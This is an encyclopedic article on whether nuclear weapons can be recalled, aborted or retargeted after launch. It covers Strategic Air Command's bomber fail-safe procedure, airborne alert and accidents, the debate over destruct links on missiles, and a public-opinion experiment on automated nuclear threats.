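# Recall, abort and retargeting of nuclear weapons after launch, with and without a crew

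## What recall, abort and retargeting mean for nuclear weapons

Recall, abort and retargeting mean calling back, stopping or redirecting a nuclear weapon after launch. Which of these a state can do depends mostly on the vehicle. A crewed bomber can turn back, but a ballistic missile cannot, because it burns its rockets for a few minutes and then coasts through space to its target. For some newer uncrewed weapons, nobody outside the programme knows what is possible.

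Suppose a government orders an attack at noon, and a missile, a bomber and a nuclear torpedo all set off at once. By one o'clock it is too late to stop the missile, because American land-based missiles reach their targets within 30 minutes of launch, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Delivery Systems* (2020). The bomber is probably still hours from its target, and if the crew receive a valid recall order, they will turn round and land with the bombs aboard. The torpedo, if it is something like Russia's autonomous Poseidon, may still be a day or two from its target. Whether anyone could stop it is guesswork, so Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green consider both possibilities in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), that Russia can recall the weapon and that it can't.

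### Platforms, delivery vehicles and the point of no return

Recall means ordering a vehicle already on its way to turn back with its weapon unused. Abort means destroying, disarming or diverting a launched weapon that cannot return. Retargeting means changing the target a weapon will strike, before launch or in flight. Abort and retargeting overlap slightly, since one way to abort a strike is to give the weapon a harmless destination. The physicist Sherman Frankel proposed an abort system in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). For cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, he suggested a signal that would make the guidance computer disarm the warhead and steer for an empty stretch of ocean.

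The retargeting that states reportedly practise happens on the ground, before launch. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, and the American missiles were reportedly aimed at the middle of the ocean instead. But Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that automation could return the entire US missile force to its wartime targets in ten seconds, and that a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would automatically revert to its wartime target. If those reports are right, this peacetime practice offers some protection if an American missile is launched by accident, but not if a Russian missile is.

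Whether recall is possible depends on the difference between a launch platform and a delivery vehicle. The launch platform is the aircraft, submarine or launcher that releases the weapon, and it may return. The delivery vehicle is the missile, torpedo or bomb that carries the warhead to the target, a one-way trip by design. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledges that people often use such terms interchangeably, and it counts an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as both platform and delivery vehicle. That classification may suit an inventory, but it obscures the difference that matters for recall.

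Each weapon also has a point of no return, the last moment someone can recall or abort it. For a missile in a silo, this is the launch. Range safety officers can blow up a test missile that strays, and could do the same to a space shuttle, but in 1990 Frankel found no self-destruct device on any nuclear-armed missile. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, still states on its page *Nuclear Use Authority* that nobody can recall or abort a nuclear missile after launch.

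A bomber's attack can be called off only until the crew releases the weapon, and that can happen earlier than the phrase "recallable bomber" suggests. A B-2 has to fly to its target to drop a bomb, but a B-52 fires cruise missiles from outside the enemy's air defences, and a cruise missile may then fly for hours. The crew can be on their way home, still obeying orders, while the missile they released is in flight and no one can recall or redirect it.

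### Mistaken and unauthorized launches

A launch is mistaken if people with the authority to order it do so because of a false belief, and unauthorized if nobody with that authority ordered it. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) draws nearly the same distinction, but uses "inadvertent" for the mistaken kind, in which a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires in what it believes is retaliation.

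A mistaken launch could begin with a false alarm like the one on the night of 26 September 1983. Soviet warning satellites reported several missiles rising from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that he judged the alarm false. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, ranks such false alarms among the most dangerous incidents on record, along with violations of the command protocol, which are the most likely cause of an unauthorized launch.

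A stop order serves a different purpose in each case. After a mistaken launch, the leaders who gave the order must withdraw it. The crews are loyal, the codes are valid and everyone is listening, but somebody has to discover that the warning was false, and the leaders have to believe it, before the point of no return. Recall suits this situation well if there is time.

After an unauthorized launch, leaders will already want to stop the weapon, but they must first find out about the launch and then reach a vehicle whose crew may not want to listen. Recall will work if an honest crew set off because of a forged order or a misunderstanding. If the crew deliberately acted without authority, recall won't work, and only a device that acts on the weapon without their help can stop it. Frankel designed his system mainly for this second case. He also recognized that only people with the authority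 to launch can declare a launch unauthorized, so the same people must have the power to destroy the weapon. If a government delegates launch authority during a war, it must delegate destruct authority too.

### Negative and positive control

Negative control covers the measures that prevent nuclear use without a proper order, and positive control covers those that make sure forces carry out a proper order. States want both, so that the weapons always work when the leadership wants them to and never otherwise. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) calls this the always/never problem, using the political scientist Peter Feaver's term.

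A permissive action link is an electronic lock in the warhead that needs a code and allows only a few tries. It prevents a thief or a rogue officer from arming the weapon, or at least from arming it quickly, but it also stops a loyal officer who lacks the code and whose headquarters has been destroyed. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, heavily safeguarded weapons are also more likely to be lost in a crisis before anyone can use them. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, examines the opposite choice, letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. He argues that this raises the chance of nuclear use even if neither side has crossed the other's declared limits.

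Soviet safeguards against unauthorized launch created a need for other systems to ensure that an authorized order would get through. Podvig explains that in peacetime, Soviet launch equipment physically could not act on a launch order until the leadership had sent a preliminary command to switch it on. The designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But a force that cannot fire without word from Moscow gives an enemy a reason to destroy Moscow first. The Soviet Union therefore added reserve command posts and Perimeter, a system whose command missiles could carry a launch order directly to individual silos.

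Other states balance these aims differently, and some change the balance as a crisis develops. Narang thinks Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime but would hand over the ability to fire some of them early in a war with India, because it could not count on its communications surviving. According to the Arms Control Association, the US Air Force builds its missile software so that stopping a launch is far easier than enabling one. Some improvements serve both aims, such as a more reliable radio, which carries attack and recall orders equally well.

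### What a lost message does

A bomber crew in the air needs a rule for what to do if it receives no further orders. The rule can be to attack only if an authenticated order to do so (a go order) arrives, or to attack unless a recall order arrives.

The US Air Force chose to require a go order. In the *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958), the service's head told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that crews would learn before take-off where on their route they must turn for home if the "go" word had not come. The Air Force soon named this arrangement "positive control", but this text calls it the fail-safe procedure to avoid confusion with the general term. Headquarters could still recall the aircraft and, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a Cold War report, would most likely do so long before they reached the turning point. The turn-back rule was for cases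 in which no order of any kind got through.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND research institute, compared bombers that attack only if they receive a go order with bombers that attack unless they are recalled. In a false alarm, a bomber with a dead radio comes home under the go-order rule, but under the recall rule it flies on and starts a war. Wohlstetter thought this was perhaps the worst way to start one. The disadvantage of the go-order rule is that in a real attack, any bomber that doesn't receive the order turns back, whereas under the recall rule it would continue to its target.

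A missed message does far more harm under a recall system than under the fail-safe procedure. In Air Force tests, the go order reached 95 percent of the aircraft, so with 100 bombers the fail-safe procedure would keep about five out of a war they were supposed to fight. If recall orders did no better, and each aircraft's radio failed independently, the chance that all 100 would hear the recall is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. Even if only one aircraft in a thousand missed the message, the chance that at least one bomber would fly on is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or nearly 10 percent, for a single false alarm and about 63 percent over ten. In practice, one broken transmitter would cut off many aircraft at once, so failures would be less frequent but larger. The calculations still support Wohlstetter's warning that with hundreds of vehicles and repeated false alarms, accidental war would become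 close to certain.

Keeping the bombers on the ground until the evidence was beyond doubt would have left them exposed to the attack they were meant to deter. But under the go-order rule, an enemy who destroyed the command network early enough could stop the order from arriving, and the bombers would turn back. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) therefore treats retaliation as a matter of protecting command centres and their communications as well as the aircraft and missiles.

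Missiles never had an equivalent of the bombers' fail-safe procedure. The Air Force's chief of staff wanted that procedure partly because nobody would want to launch missiles on a warning that might prove false. Two years later, planners at the National Security Council doubted that American doctrine would permit launching "irrecallable" missiles on warning alone, according to declassified records described in *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001).

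### Vehicles that leave before the decision

Every nuclear missile already flies without a person aboard, guided by inertial sensors and sometimes by the stars, but people launch it only after deciding to attack. An uncrewed aircraft on patrol takes off before that decision, which may never come. The same would be true of a missile or torpedo that could loiter while waiting for permission to strike, so its launch would no longer mean that an attack had begun. The Poseidon torpedo poses a related problem because so much time could pass between its launch and its arrival.

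Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state which sends uncrewed nuclear platforms on patrol has in effect delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to a mix of radio links and onboard automation. That is a little strong if the automation can only bring the aircraft home when the radio goes quiet, but they are right that software takes on the crew's responsibilities. In the fail-safe procedure, a crew checks the go order and turns back if none arrives. Without a crew, software has to do both, including during a lost link, when the vehicle no longer receives signals from its operators. Its designers must choose years in advance whether it continues or turns back when it receives no order. They could also deliberately cut the radio link, which would close off some routes for hackers, but then nobody could recall the vehicle.

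One dispute is over whether armed missiles should have a destruct link, a radio link by which the owner could destroy or disarm them in flight. The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles in the Cold War, refused to install one because it feared that the Soviets might learn to use it, as the journalist Eric Schlosser relates in a passage quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. Frankel maintained that secret codes could make such a link safe from an enemy, and that a state without one cannot undo a launch it never ordered. Another dispute is over whether aircraft carrying nuclear weapons should always have a crew. Supporters argue that people on board keep physical control when the radio fails or an intruder gets into the software. The case for leaving the crew out rests largely on endurance, since an aircraft that can stay up for days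 is harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

The same organization can take different views on missiles and aircraft. The Strategic Air Command would not accept a signal to its missiles that an enemy might send, but it flew its bombers under a rule that let an enemy turn them back by blocking a signal.

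## How crewed bombers are sent out and called back

The fail-safe procedure arose because bombers had little time to escape an attack. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to take 45 days to go to war, and by the early 1960s it had cut this to 15 minutes. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a once-secret study for the Pentagon (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), attributes the change to the growing Soviet ability to destroy SAC's aircraft on the ground, first with bombers and then with missiles. An aircraft could escape only by taking off before the attack arrived, in response to a warning that might be wrong.

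SAC dealt with this by separating the decision to have the bombers take off from the decision to have them attack. The first had to come within minutes, but the second could wait for hours while the bombers flew.

### The case for launching on an uncertain warning

In the 1958 memorandum that described the procedure to the Joint Chiefs, the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff complained that the warning network gave too little notice, that the government took too long to decide, and that nobody had the authority to launch the alert force, the bombers that SAC kept armed and ready. He expected missiles to make all of this worse. The coming early-warning radars would probably pick up false targets, so nobody could be sure in the first minutes of an alarm that an attack was real. He would send bombers at once, but he would not want to fire American missiles in those minutes because they "could not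 be turned back".

By the time he told the Joint Chiefs, he had already ordered SAC's commander, on 1 March 1958, to launch the alert force automatically in a "defense emergency". The Air Force could therefore decide when the bombers took off, but only higher authority could give the go order.

His argument is strongest for a false missile alarm. People would know within about half an hour that the alarm was false, because no warheads would have landed. Bombers from American bases would still be far from their turning point by then, while missiles fired on the same alarm would already be landing.

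He overstated his case, though, when he wrote that a false alarm would involve not "the slightest risk". He considered only the danger that a bomber would attack without an order, and left out crashes, how the launch might look to the Soviets, and the possibility that leaders who believed the false alarm would send the go order.

### From the alarm to the turn for home

The sequence began when radar in northern Canada, in Alaska or on ships at sea picked up shapes nobody could identify. Time, which described the procedure when it was new, reported that SAC then declared an alert, and its commander or a deputy, in an underground post near Omaha, chose one of scores of ready-made war plans. A controller there could dial one number and speak through a loudspeaker in the control room of every SAC bomber base in the United States. SAC wanted to pass the alarm within a minute and a half, leaving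 crews the rest of their 15 minutes to get off the ground.

The crews waited near their aircraft, which stood at the end of the runway with bombs aboard. Strategic Air Command began this ground alert on 1 October 1957 and had 11 percent of its 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers on alert that year, according to its official history of the alert force, *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991). The share reached a third in 1960 and half in July 1961.

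Once airborne, the bombers headed towards their targets, and the crews didn't know whether this was a drill or a war. Each crew had learned its turning point before take-off. It lay outside enemy territory and varied from mission to mission. The crews listened to the radio on the way there. If the order came, SAC's headquarters would send it through the Air Force's worldwide network to ground stations along the route, and each station would pass it to the aircraft that contacted it.

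A crew that received the order still had to check it with their base command, test the message and the frequency for signs of an enemy decoy, and get a further order confirming it. Time reported that normally only the president could authorize the attack, but a group of top officials in Washington could do so if he was unable to act. Time did not report that the Eisenhower administration had also begun to delegate the decision in advance for emergencies. Burr (2010) counts this delegation among the most sensitive official secrets of the Cold War.

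If no order came, the rules required the crew to turn for home at the set point, but no machine enforced this. Burr quotes a former Air Force pilot, Don Clawson, who recalled that the B-52 had no electronic lock to stop its crew from arming and dropping the bombs. Clawson wrote that, in hindsight, the total reliance on the crews' integrity amazed him.

Launching the bombers and sending them to attack also required different authority if SAC's headquarters was gone. From February 1961 to July 1990, SAC always had a command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air with a general aboard. According to Wainstein and colleagues, this general could launch the bombers on his own authority if he had established that none of his superiors in SAC could act. He needed a valid order from the Joint Chiefs to send them on to their targets.

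### After the go order

Until a crew receives the go order, it goes home if it hears nothing. Once it has the order, it attacks unless it is called back, which is the rule Wohlstetter feared. Headquarters could still call the bombers back until they released their bombs, as Time reported, but only if the message reached every aircraft.

No president ever sent SAC's bombers a real go order, so no one has had to test whether a recall would reach them all. Time reported that bombers launched in the early alarms over unidentified radar blips had never reached their turning points. This was the American government's account, given in reply to Soviet complaints about the flights. If it is accurate, ordinary recall orders brought the bombers back in every one of these false alarms before the turn-back rule applied.

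### How often the messages failed

In October 1957 General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, wrote that redirecting his bombers by high-frequency radio after launch would be "next to impossible". Wainstein and colleagues think he was probably exaggerating, and he did want money for better radios. But his messages had to travel by indirect channels to distant offshore stations run by a separate Air Force service.

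SAC tested the arrangement between 15 November 1957 and 15 January 1958, under the code name Noahs Ark. It divided the outbound flights into 12 general routes with ground stations along them. The crews tried to pick up a go code from those stations before reaching the turning point, and after the flight they reported to headquarters what they had received. Of the 65 missions, 50 (77 percent) succeeded. The main causes of failure were poorly briefed crews and shortcomings in the supporting ground facilities.

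The 77 percent is well below the 95 percent the chief of staff reported to the Joint Chiefs soon afterwards. Both figures may be right, because his was a share of aircraft and the test result was a share of missions. A mission could include several aircraft, so one crew that missed the code might have made the whole mission count as a failure even if the others heard it. He may also have drawn on other flights. If 77 percent is closer to the truth, about 23 of every 100 bombers would have turned back in a real war, and the test took place with no enemy jamming the radio or bombing the stations.

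These failures weakened deterrence but not the protection against accidental war. General Nathan Twining, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the procedure foolproof, and it very nearly was against radio failure. SAC later put most of its effort into making sure the go order would arrive.

Part of the trouble was that SAC shared its long-distance lines with the rest of the Air Force. During an exercise in August 1957, messages piled up in Japan and the Middle East. In 1958 SAC campaigned for its own high-frequency system, on which its controllers could send go orders, recalls and diversions directly. Air Force headquarters refused because it had already put more than a third of a billion dollars into the common network.

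Some of the most important bomber routes crossed Maine, Labrador and Greenland, where radio communications were poor for much of the 1950s because the aurora absorbs signals. Single-sideband radio worked far better, and by March 1960 SAC had four ground stations using it to talk to its bombers. Their transmitters were fixed and unprotected, though, and nuclear explosions might have blacked out the signal anyway.

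As a further backup, SAC prepared rockets that would broadcast a recorded order to attack from high above the earth. It had the first ones ready in Nebraska in 1963 and moved the system to Minuteman missiles in 1967.

The US military still measures the probability that crews will receive a valid attack order and carry it out. But according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, it does not combine this figure with its estimates of how reliably the weapons work, so the overall chance that an order would lead to a successful attack is unknown. The measure concerns attack orders, so it would not show how well a recall would work.

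### Keeping armed bombers in the air

From 1958, SAC experimented with keeping some of its B-52s airborne around the clock. Unlike bombers on ground alert, these did not depend on warning of an attack. Power saw this airborne alert as insurance against a surprise missile attack on his bases and thought it would strengthen American diplomacy. Burr adds that it suited a pre-emptive attack, since the bombers would already be closer to their targets.

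The first trial, Head Start, ran from Loring Air Force Base in Maine between September and December 1958. B-52s followed a route over Canada and Greenland, refuelling in the air, and SAC's headquarters sent them frequent radio messages known as Foxtrots. Most required no answer, but a "no test" Foxtrot would have committed the crew to combat. The routine messages regularly showed crews that their radios worked, but without replies, headquarters could not be sure who had heard them.

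The Head Start bombers carried a new type of hydrogen bomb that was ready for use without crews having to insert the nuclear components, as they did with the older type. John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to confine the trial to Loring, so that a crash on take-off or landing could scatter radioactive material at only one base. A B-52 had caught fire there in June, and another crashed near the base in early September. President Eisenhower didn't let the Head Start bombers carry nuclear weapons until mid-October.

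Air Force leaders were sceptical of the results and made SAC redo its report. The second version still did not settle how many bombers SAC could keep in the air or how the flying would affect the aircraft. A follow-up from March to June 1959 kept five B-52s in the air at all times, supported by ten tankers, with crews flying 24-hour sorties. By 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 such sorties. It got permission to announce them that January, provided it called them "airborne indoctrination training".

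During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, SAC moved from training to a real alert. Within 24 hours it went from about 12 airborne-alert flights a day to an average of 65 B-52s in the air at any moment, carrying more than 200 weapons, and it kept this up until 21 November. More than 2,000 flights carried hydrogen bombs and returned without a serious accident. This was the largest trial of the rule that a bomber does not attack without a go order, but nobody knows what would have happened if the order had been sent and then withdrawn.

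The crisis did expose problems with communications on the ground. SAC scattered its medium bombers among civilian airports and military bases outside the command, and found that its plans for getting radio equipment to them were seriously deficient. Mobile links to Looking Glass took too long to set up, and the build-up of other forces in the Southeast overloaded the military circuits. A bomber on a runway that missed a message would have taken off late or not at all.

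SAC rehearsed more of the war plan in later exercises. In Global Shield, first held in July 1979, units brought hundreds of bombers, tankers and missiles to alert. Aircraft and their ground teams dispersed to other bases, and crews flew practice attacks over ranges where radar scored their aim. According to the command's history, this was the first time SAC had exercised every phase of its part in the plan short of nuclear war.

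### Palomares and Thule

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker during refuelling near the Spanish coast, and both aircraft crashed near the village of Palomares. Seven crew members died and four survived. The bomber carried four nuclear weapons. The conventional explosive in two of them went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. The United States shipped 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation home for disposal. It found the last bomb only after a long search on land and at sea.

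Two years later, in January 1968, a B-52 with four weapons crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The crash caused political damage as well as contamination. Canada had agreed to the overflights, but American officials had never asked Denmark for permission to fly nuclear weapons over Greenland, because they believed earlier agreements already allowed it. Danish officials had gradually become aware of the weapons and kept quiet about them until the crash.

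In 1961, two B-52s on airborne-alert flights crashed with nuclear bombs aboard, one near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the other near Yuba City, California. These crashes are hard to reconcile with Strategic Air Command's history, which says that alert operations went without incident until Palomares.

SAC stopped the flights shortly after the Thule crash. Its history says the two accidents alone would not have ended them, and cites rising costs and a missile force that could now survive an attack and respond quickly. Those reasons are plausible, but the timing suggests that the Thule crash was decisive.

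The fail-safe procedure did not protect against accidents like these, because an aircraft can crash whatever its orders. Bombers on ground alert took off armed only when there was an alarm. Airborne alert kept a few armed bombers in the air every day so that a surprise attack could not catch the whole force on the ground.

### Changing the target in flight

A crew needs only one instruction to turn back, but much more information to attack a new target. The crew must know where the target is, how to get past the defences around it, and when to arrive to avoid the explosion of another weapon. The bomber also needs enough fuel to reach the target and, preferably, a friendly airfield afterwards.

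Fuel is probably the easiest of these to provide. According to the U.S. Air Force doctrine manual *Nuclear Operations* (1998), tankers extend a bomber's range and let commanders redirect the bomber to other targets, including mobile ones.

Deciding where the bomber should go is harder. Headquarters would need to know which targets other weapons had already destroyed and which of its bombers were still flying. In the 1960s, when planners wanted presidents to be able to fight a nuclear war in stages, SAC's airborne command post could do very little of this. Wainstein and colleagues report that it lacked the long-distance radio to control bombers near enemy territory or receive their reports. Its staff was too small to work out what forces each side had left. The Joint Chiefs concluded that once national leaders had ordered an attack, they would not have continuous and effective control over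 what followed.

The Joint Chiefs were partly arguing for a bigger command aircraft, so they had reason to stress the weaknesses. But their conclusion applies to recall as well as retargeting, because a government can't do either once it has lost contact with its bombers.

Today, retargeting during a conflict is part of official planning. The U.S. Air Force's *Planning Considerations*, another doctrine text, describes how leaders can adapt their plans to strike mobile or previously unknown targets. It covers nuclear forces in general, and most of the specifics are secret, so it is unclear how quickly a crew in flight could take on a new target.

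### Why recall ends when the weapon leaves the aircraft

When a bomber carries gravity bombs, leaders can change their minds for almost the whole flight, because the aircraft must fly close to the target and the bombs take only a minute or two to fall.

With cruise missiles, an attack becomes impossible to call back much earlier, because the crew release them far from the target. A missile flying 1,500 miles at 500 miles an hour takes three hours to arrive, and a recall order sent during that time will bring back only the aircraft. Frankel proposed a signal that would disarm cruise missiles in flight, but the United States has not announced that its nuclear cruise missiles carry a device for doing this.

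SAC put its first air-launched cruise missiles on alert in December 1982, at Griffiss Air Force Base in New York. The U.S. Department of Defense says the B-52 needed them because enemy air defences were improving. The missiles made the crew more likely to survive and the attack more likely to succeed, but they also left less time to call it off.

A B-52H can carry up to 20 of these missiles. If a recall arrives after the crew have released some of them, the crew can still bring the rest home, so a late recall might reduce an attack without stopping it.

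The B-2 stealth bomber carries only bombs in its nuclear role. Its successor, the B-21, will carry both bombs and a new cruise missile, so its point of no return will depend on which weapon it is using. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bomber force, activated a unit to prepare for the B-21's arrival at one of its bases in September 2026.

### Bombers off alert

President George H. W. Bush announced on the evening of 27 September 1991 that American bombers would come off alert. The next day, maintenance crews at 12 bases began unloading bombs and cruise missiles from about 40 B-52s and B-1s. By 2:59 that afternoon, Strategic Air Command had no bombers on alert for the first time in 34 years. It could have put them back on alert within 24 hours.

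A bomber that needs a day to get ready can't take off on 15 minutes' warning. In 1958 the chief of staff had in mind launching bombers on a doubtful alarm and recalling them if it proved false. The Air Force can therefore do this only if a crisis builds slowly enough for it to arm its aircraft first. In a surprise attack, or a false alarm that looks like one, American leaders could launch only missiles at once, and they can't call missiles back.

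In 2017 the Air Force's chief of staff said the service was preparing for a possible return of its nuclear bombers to 24-hour alert, which would have been expensive and might have increased the risk of accidents, according to The War Zone's *No, the USAF Hasn't Put Its Nuclear Bombers Back on 24/7 Alert*. There is no public sign that the bombers have returned to permanent alert since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026), the United States has periodically kept bombers on alert, flown continuous patrols and stationed bombers in allied countries.

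The number of nuclear-capable bombers may grow. In 2020 the Department of Defense counted 60. Roughly 30 more B-52s carried only conventional weapons because of New START, an arms treaty with Russia due to expire in February 2026, according to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force. The U.S. Air Force is ready to make all its B-52s nuclear-capable if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

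Russia and China also fly long-range nuclear bombers. France, India and Pakistan give the nuclear role to smaller combat aircraft, and several NATO allies have fighters that can deliver American nuclear bombs. All of these aircraft can physically turn back before releasing a weapon. Much less is publicly known about what their crews would do if they received no further order, and they may not all follow the American fail-safe procedure.

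Official American texts now describe bombers mainly as a way to send messages to other governments. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Operations* (2020) says nuclear-capable aircraft are valuable because they are flexible and can send signals in a crisis through changes in alert and shows of force. The 1998 manual already described it as a shortcoming of ICBMs that nobody can recall or destroy them after launch, because this made them hard to use for "posturing", whereas an enemy could watch bombers being armed and launched. The Department of Defense's 2020 handbook does list recall among the bomber's advantages, in one sentence: "Bombers may also be recalled."

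## The case for missiles that cannot be stopped after launch

People who defend unstoppable missiles want leaders to make every decision before launch. They argue that if the owner can stop a missile in flight, an enemy might learn to stop it too. A destruct link would also add parts that can break, and an enemy might hope to talk the owner into using it. Without one, a missile launched by mistake will reach its target, so they rely on safeguards on the ground.

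The United States does know how to destroy its own missiles in flight, because it prepares to do so whenever it tests one.

### How the test system works

About three times a year, the Air Force picks a deployed Minuteman III at random, ships it to Vandenberg in California and replaces the nuclear warhead with test equipment. According to Keller, in *Boeing to help Air Force keep Minuteman III ICBM guidance systems on target*, this equipment transmits data on the missile's components, tracks its flight and lets personnel destroy the missile if it performs poorly or goes off course. Boeing (2006), which supplies the hardware, calls this "command destruct". A radio signal sets off explosives on the airframe, so a failing missile comes down inside the test range.

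Traditionally, a range safety officer watches the tracking data and decides whether to send the destruct signal. Frankel mentions in a note that one officer came within seconds of destroying the third Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, on its test flight.

The Navy has considered having the missile's own computer end the flight automatically. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* quotes a Navy research notice on systems that compare the missile's position with a planned path and end the flight if the missile crosses a boundary. The Air Force has calculated that a human takes three and a half seconds longer than such a system. This is difficult for the Navy because a missile launched underwater gets no satellite navigation signal until it breaks the surface.

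The main objection to a destruct link is that an enemy could copy its radio command. An automatic system like this needs no such command, but it acts only on missiles that go off course, so it would not stop a missile that was launched on a false alarm and is flying where its crew aimed it.

Some press reports have mistaken work on this test equipment for a plan to put destruct systems on armed missiles. In July 2018 the Air Force gave Boeing $15.5 million to develop a new flight termination receiver, the part that picks up the destruct signal. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, wrote that the project would let intercontinental missiles self-destruct after launch. It quoted the trade publication Defense Industry Daily, whose headline referred to "a new nuclear failsafe".

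That November the Air Force gave Boeing another $70.5 million for work that included flight termination receivers. Carlson (2018), in *Boeing awarded $70.5M for Minuteman III nuclear ballistic missile work*, calls the programme "Flight Test, Telemetry, and Termination", so the receivers are almost certainly for test missiles, which fly without nuclear warheads. The National Interest's headline is misleading in the same way, although its article explains that the Navy was concerned with test firings.

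### An enemy with the code

According to Schlosser, SAC feared that if its missiles had a destruct link, the Soviets might find a way to detonate all of them in midflight. That risk is different from the risk of losing some missiles to separate faults. Suppose 400 missiles each have a 10 percent chance of failing for separate reasons. The owner will lose about 40, and an enemy can't count on losing many fewer than 360 targets. Now add a 1 percent chance that the enemy has the destruct code for the whole force. The average loss rises by only about four missiles, but there is now a 1 percent chance of no retaliation at all. An enemy who wrongly believed it had the code might also attack, so the link could weaken deterrence even if no one ever broke it.

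In the 2024 article that Amida republished, the retired general John Allen and the technology executive Peter Levin explain SAC's refusal by citing Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. They say General Power objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let knowledgeable agents "dud" the weapon. But Schlosser's own essay, *Almost Everything Dr. Strangelove Was True* (Common Dreams, 2014), attributes the remark to an unnamed "top Air Force general" who was talking about "the very existence of the lock capability". He meant coded locks that prevent a launch, so the remark isn't direct evidence of why SAC rejected a destruct link. The speaker may well have been Power, and the same worry applies to a destruct link. If saboteurs could disable the Minuteman force through its locks, they might do the same through a radio link from much further away.

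Air Force leaders at first treated the risk of sabotage as a decisive objection to coded locks on their missiles, but they later judged the risk tolerable and accepted the locks in the 1970s. This suggests that they might also change their minds about a destruct link. A link is harder to protect than a lock, though, because it has to receive outside signals while the missile is in flight.

Even Frankel, who trusted secret codes to protect a destruct link, conceded that no general principle could reduce the probability of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, told him, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Almost any destruct link would fail that standard, but so would launching missiles without one, because nobody could undo a mistaken launch.

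### Parts that might fail

Copying the test system onto armed missiles would not be enough, because its explosives destroy the missile while the engines are still burning, and they burn for only a few minutes. Frankel expected that detecting a launch, working out whether anyone had authorized it and sending the order could easily take longer. By then the warheads would be coasting through space. Each re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead on its way down, would therefore need its own antenna, receiver and means of destruction, so a Trident II with four warheads would need four sets.

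All of this would have to sit ready for years and never go off by accident. In a war, a faulty receiver could remove a warhead from the retaliation, whereas on a test flight it only wastes the test. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were extremely uncomfortable with destruct links, mainly because the links would add complexity and unreliability.

The commanders were even more hostile to permissive action links, the coded locks that the Navy's weapons then lacked. If forced to choose, they showed some preference for the destruct link. Frankel attributes this to the fact that a lock can prevent a commander from firing a weapon in his charge, whereas a destruct link acts after he has fired it. He does not say how many commanders he spoke to, so this is only a hint of naval opinion, but it suggests that they cared about being trusted with their weapons as well as about reliability.

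The military had also raised the reliability argument against locks. According to the Common Dreams essay, commanders feared that mechanical safety devices would make weapons less dependable. Nobody knows how much a destruct link would reduce a missile's reliability. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors, and asked former officials including two secretaries of defense, but found no official study of the idea. So in 1990 the argument was based on engineering instinct. That instinct is reasonable, since extra parts add ways to fail, but without an estimate nobody can weigh the lost reliability against the protection.

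### A threat that nobody can withdraw

The third argument comes from the theory of nuclear bargaining. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

If an enemy knew that missiles had a destruct link, which lets their owner destroy them in flight, it could respond to a launch by demanding that the owner destroy them within ten minutes or face a much larger attack. Leaders who can't stop their missiles can't give in to this demand, so the enemy gains nothing by threatening them.

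This argument is strongest for a threat that leaders might regret carrying out, such as a limited first strike to defend an ally. It is weaker for retaliation after a nuclear attack on the missile owner's cities, because an attacker has little reason to expect the owner's leaders to change their minds. The Air Force's 1998 manual shows that not everyone in the armed forces sees irrevocability as an advantage in a crisis.

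*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested a related idea, that a nuclear threat is more believable if a computer will carry it out. In September 2023, 800 members of the British public were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read a second version with an explicit nuclear threat. About half were told that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and the rest that a computer would launch automatically if it detected the forbidden NATO action.

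People who read about the computer put the probability of nuclear use over 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. But the automated threat also made them more afraid of an accident, and they put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake over 13 points higher.

The first study was worded rather strongly, with a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

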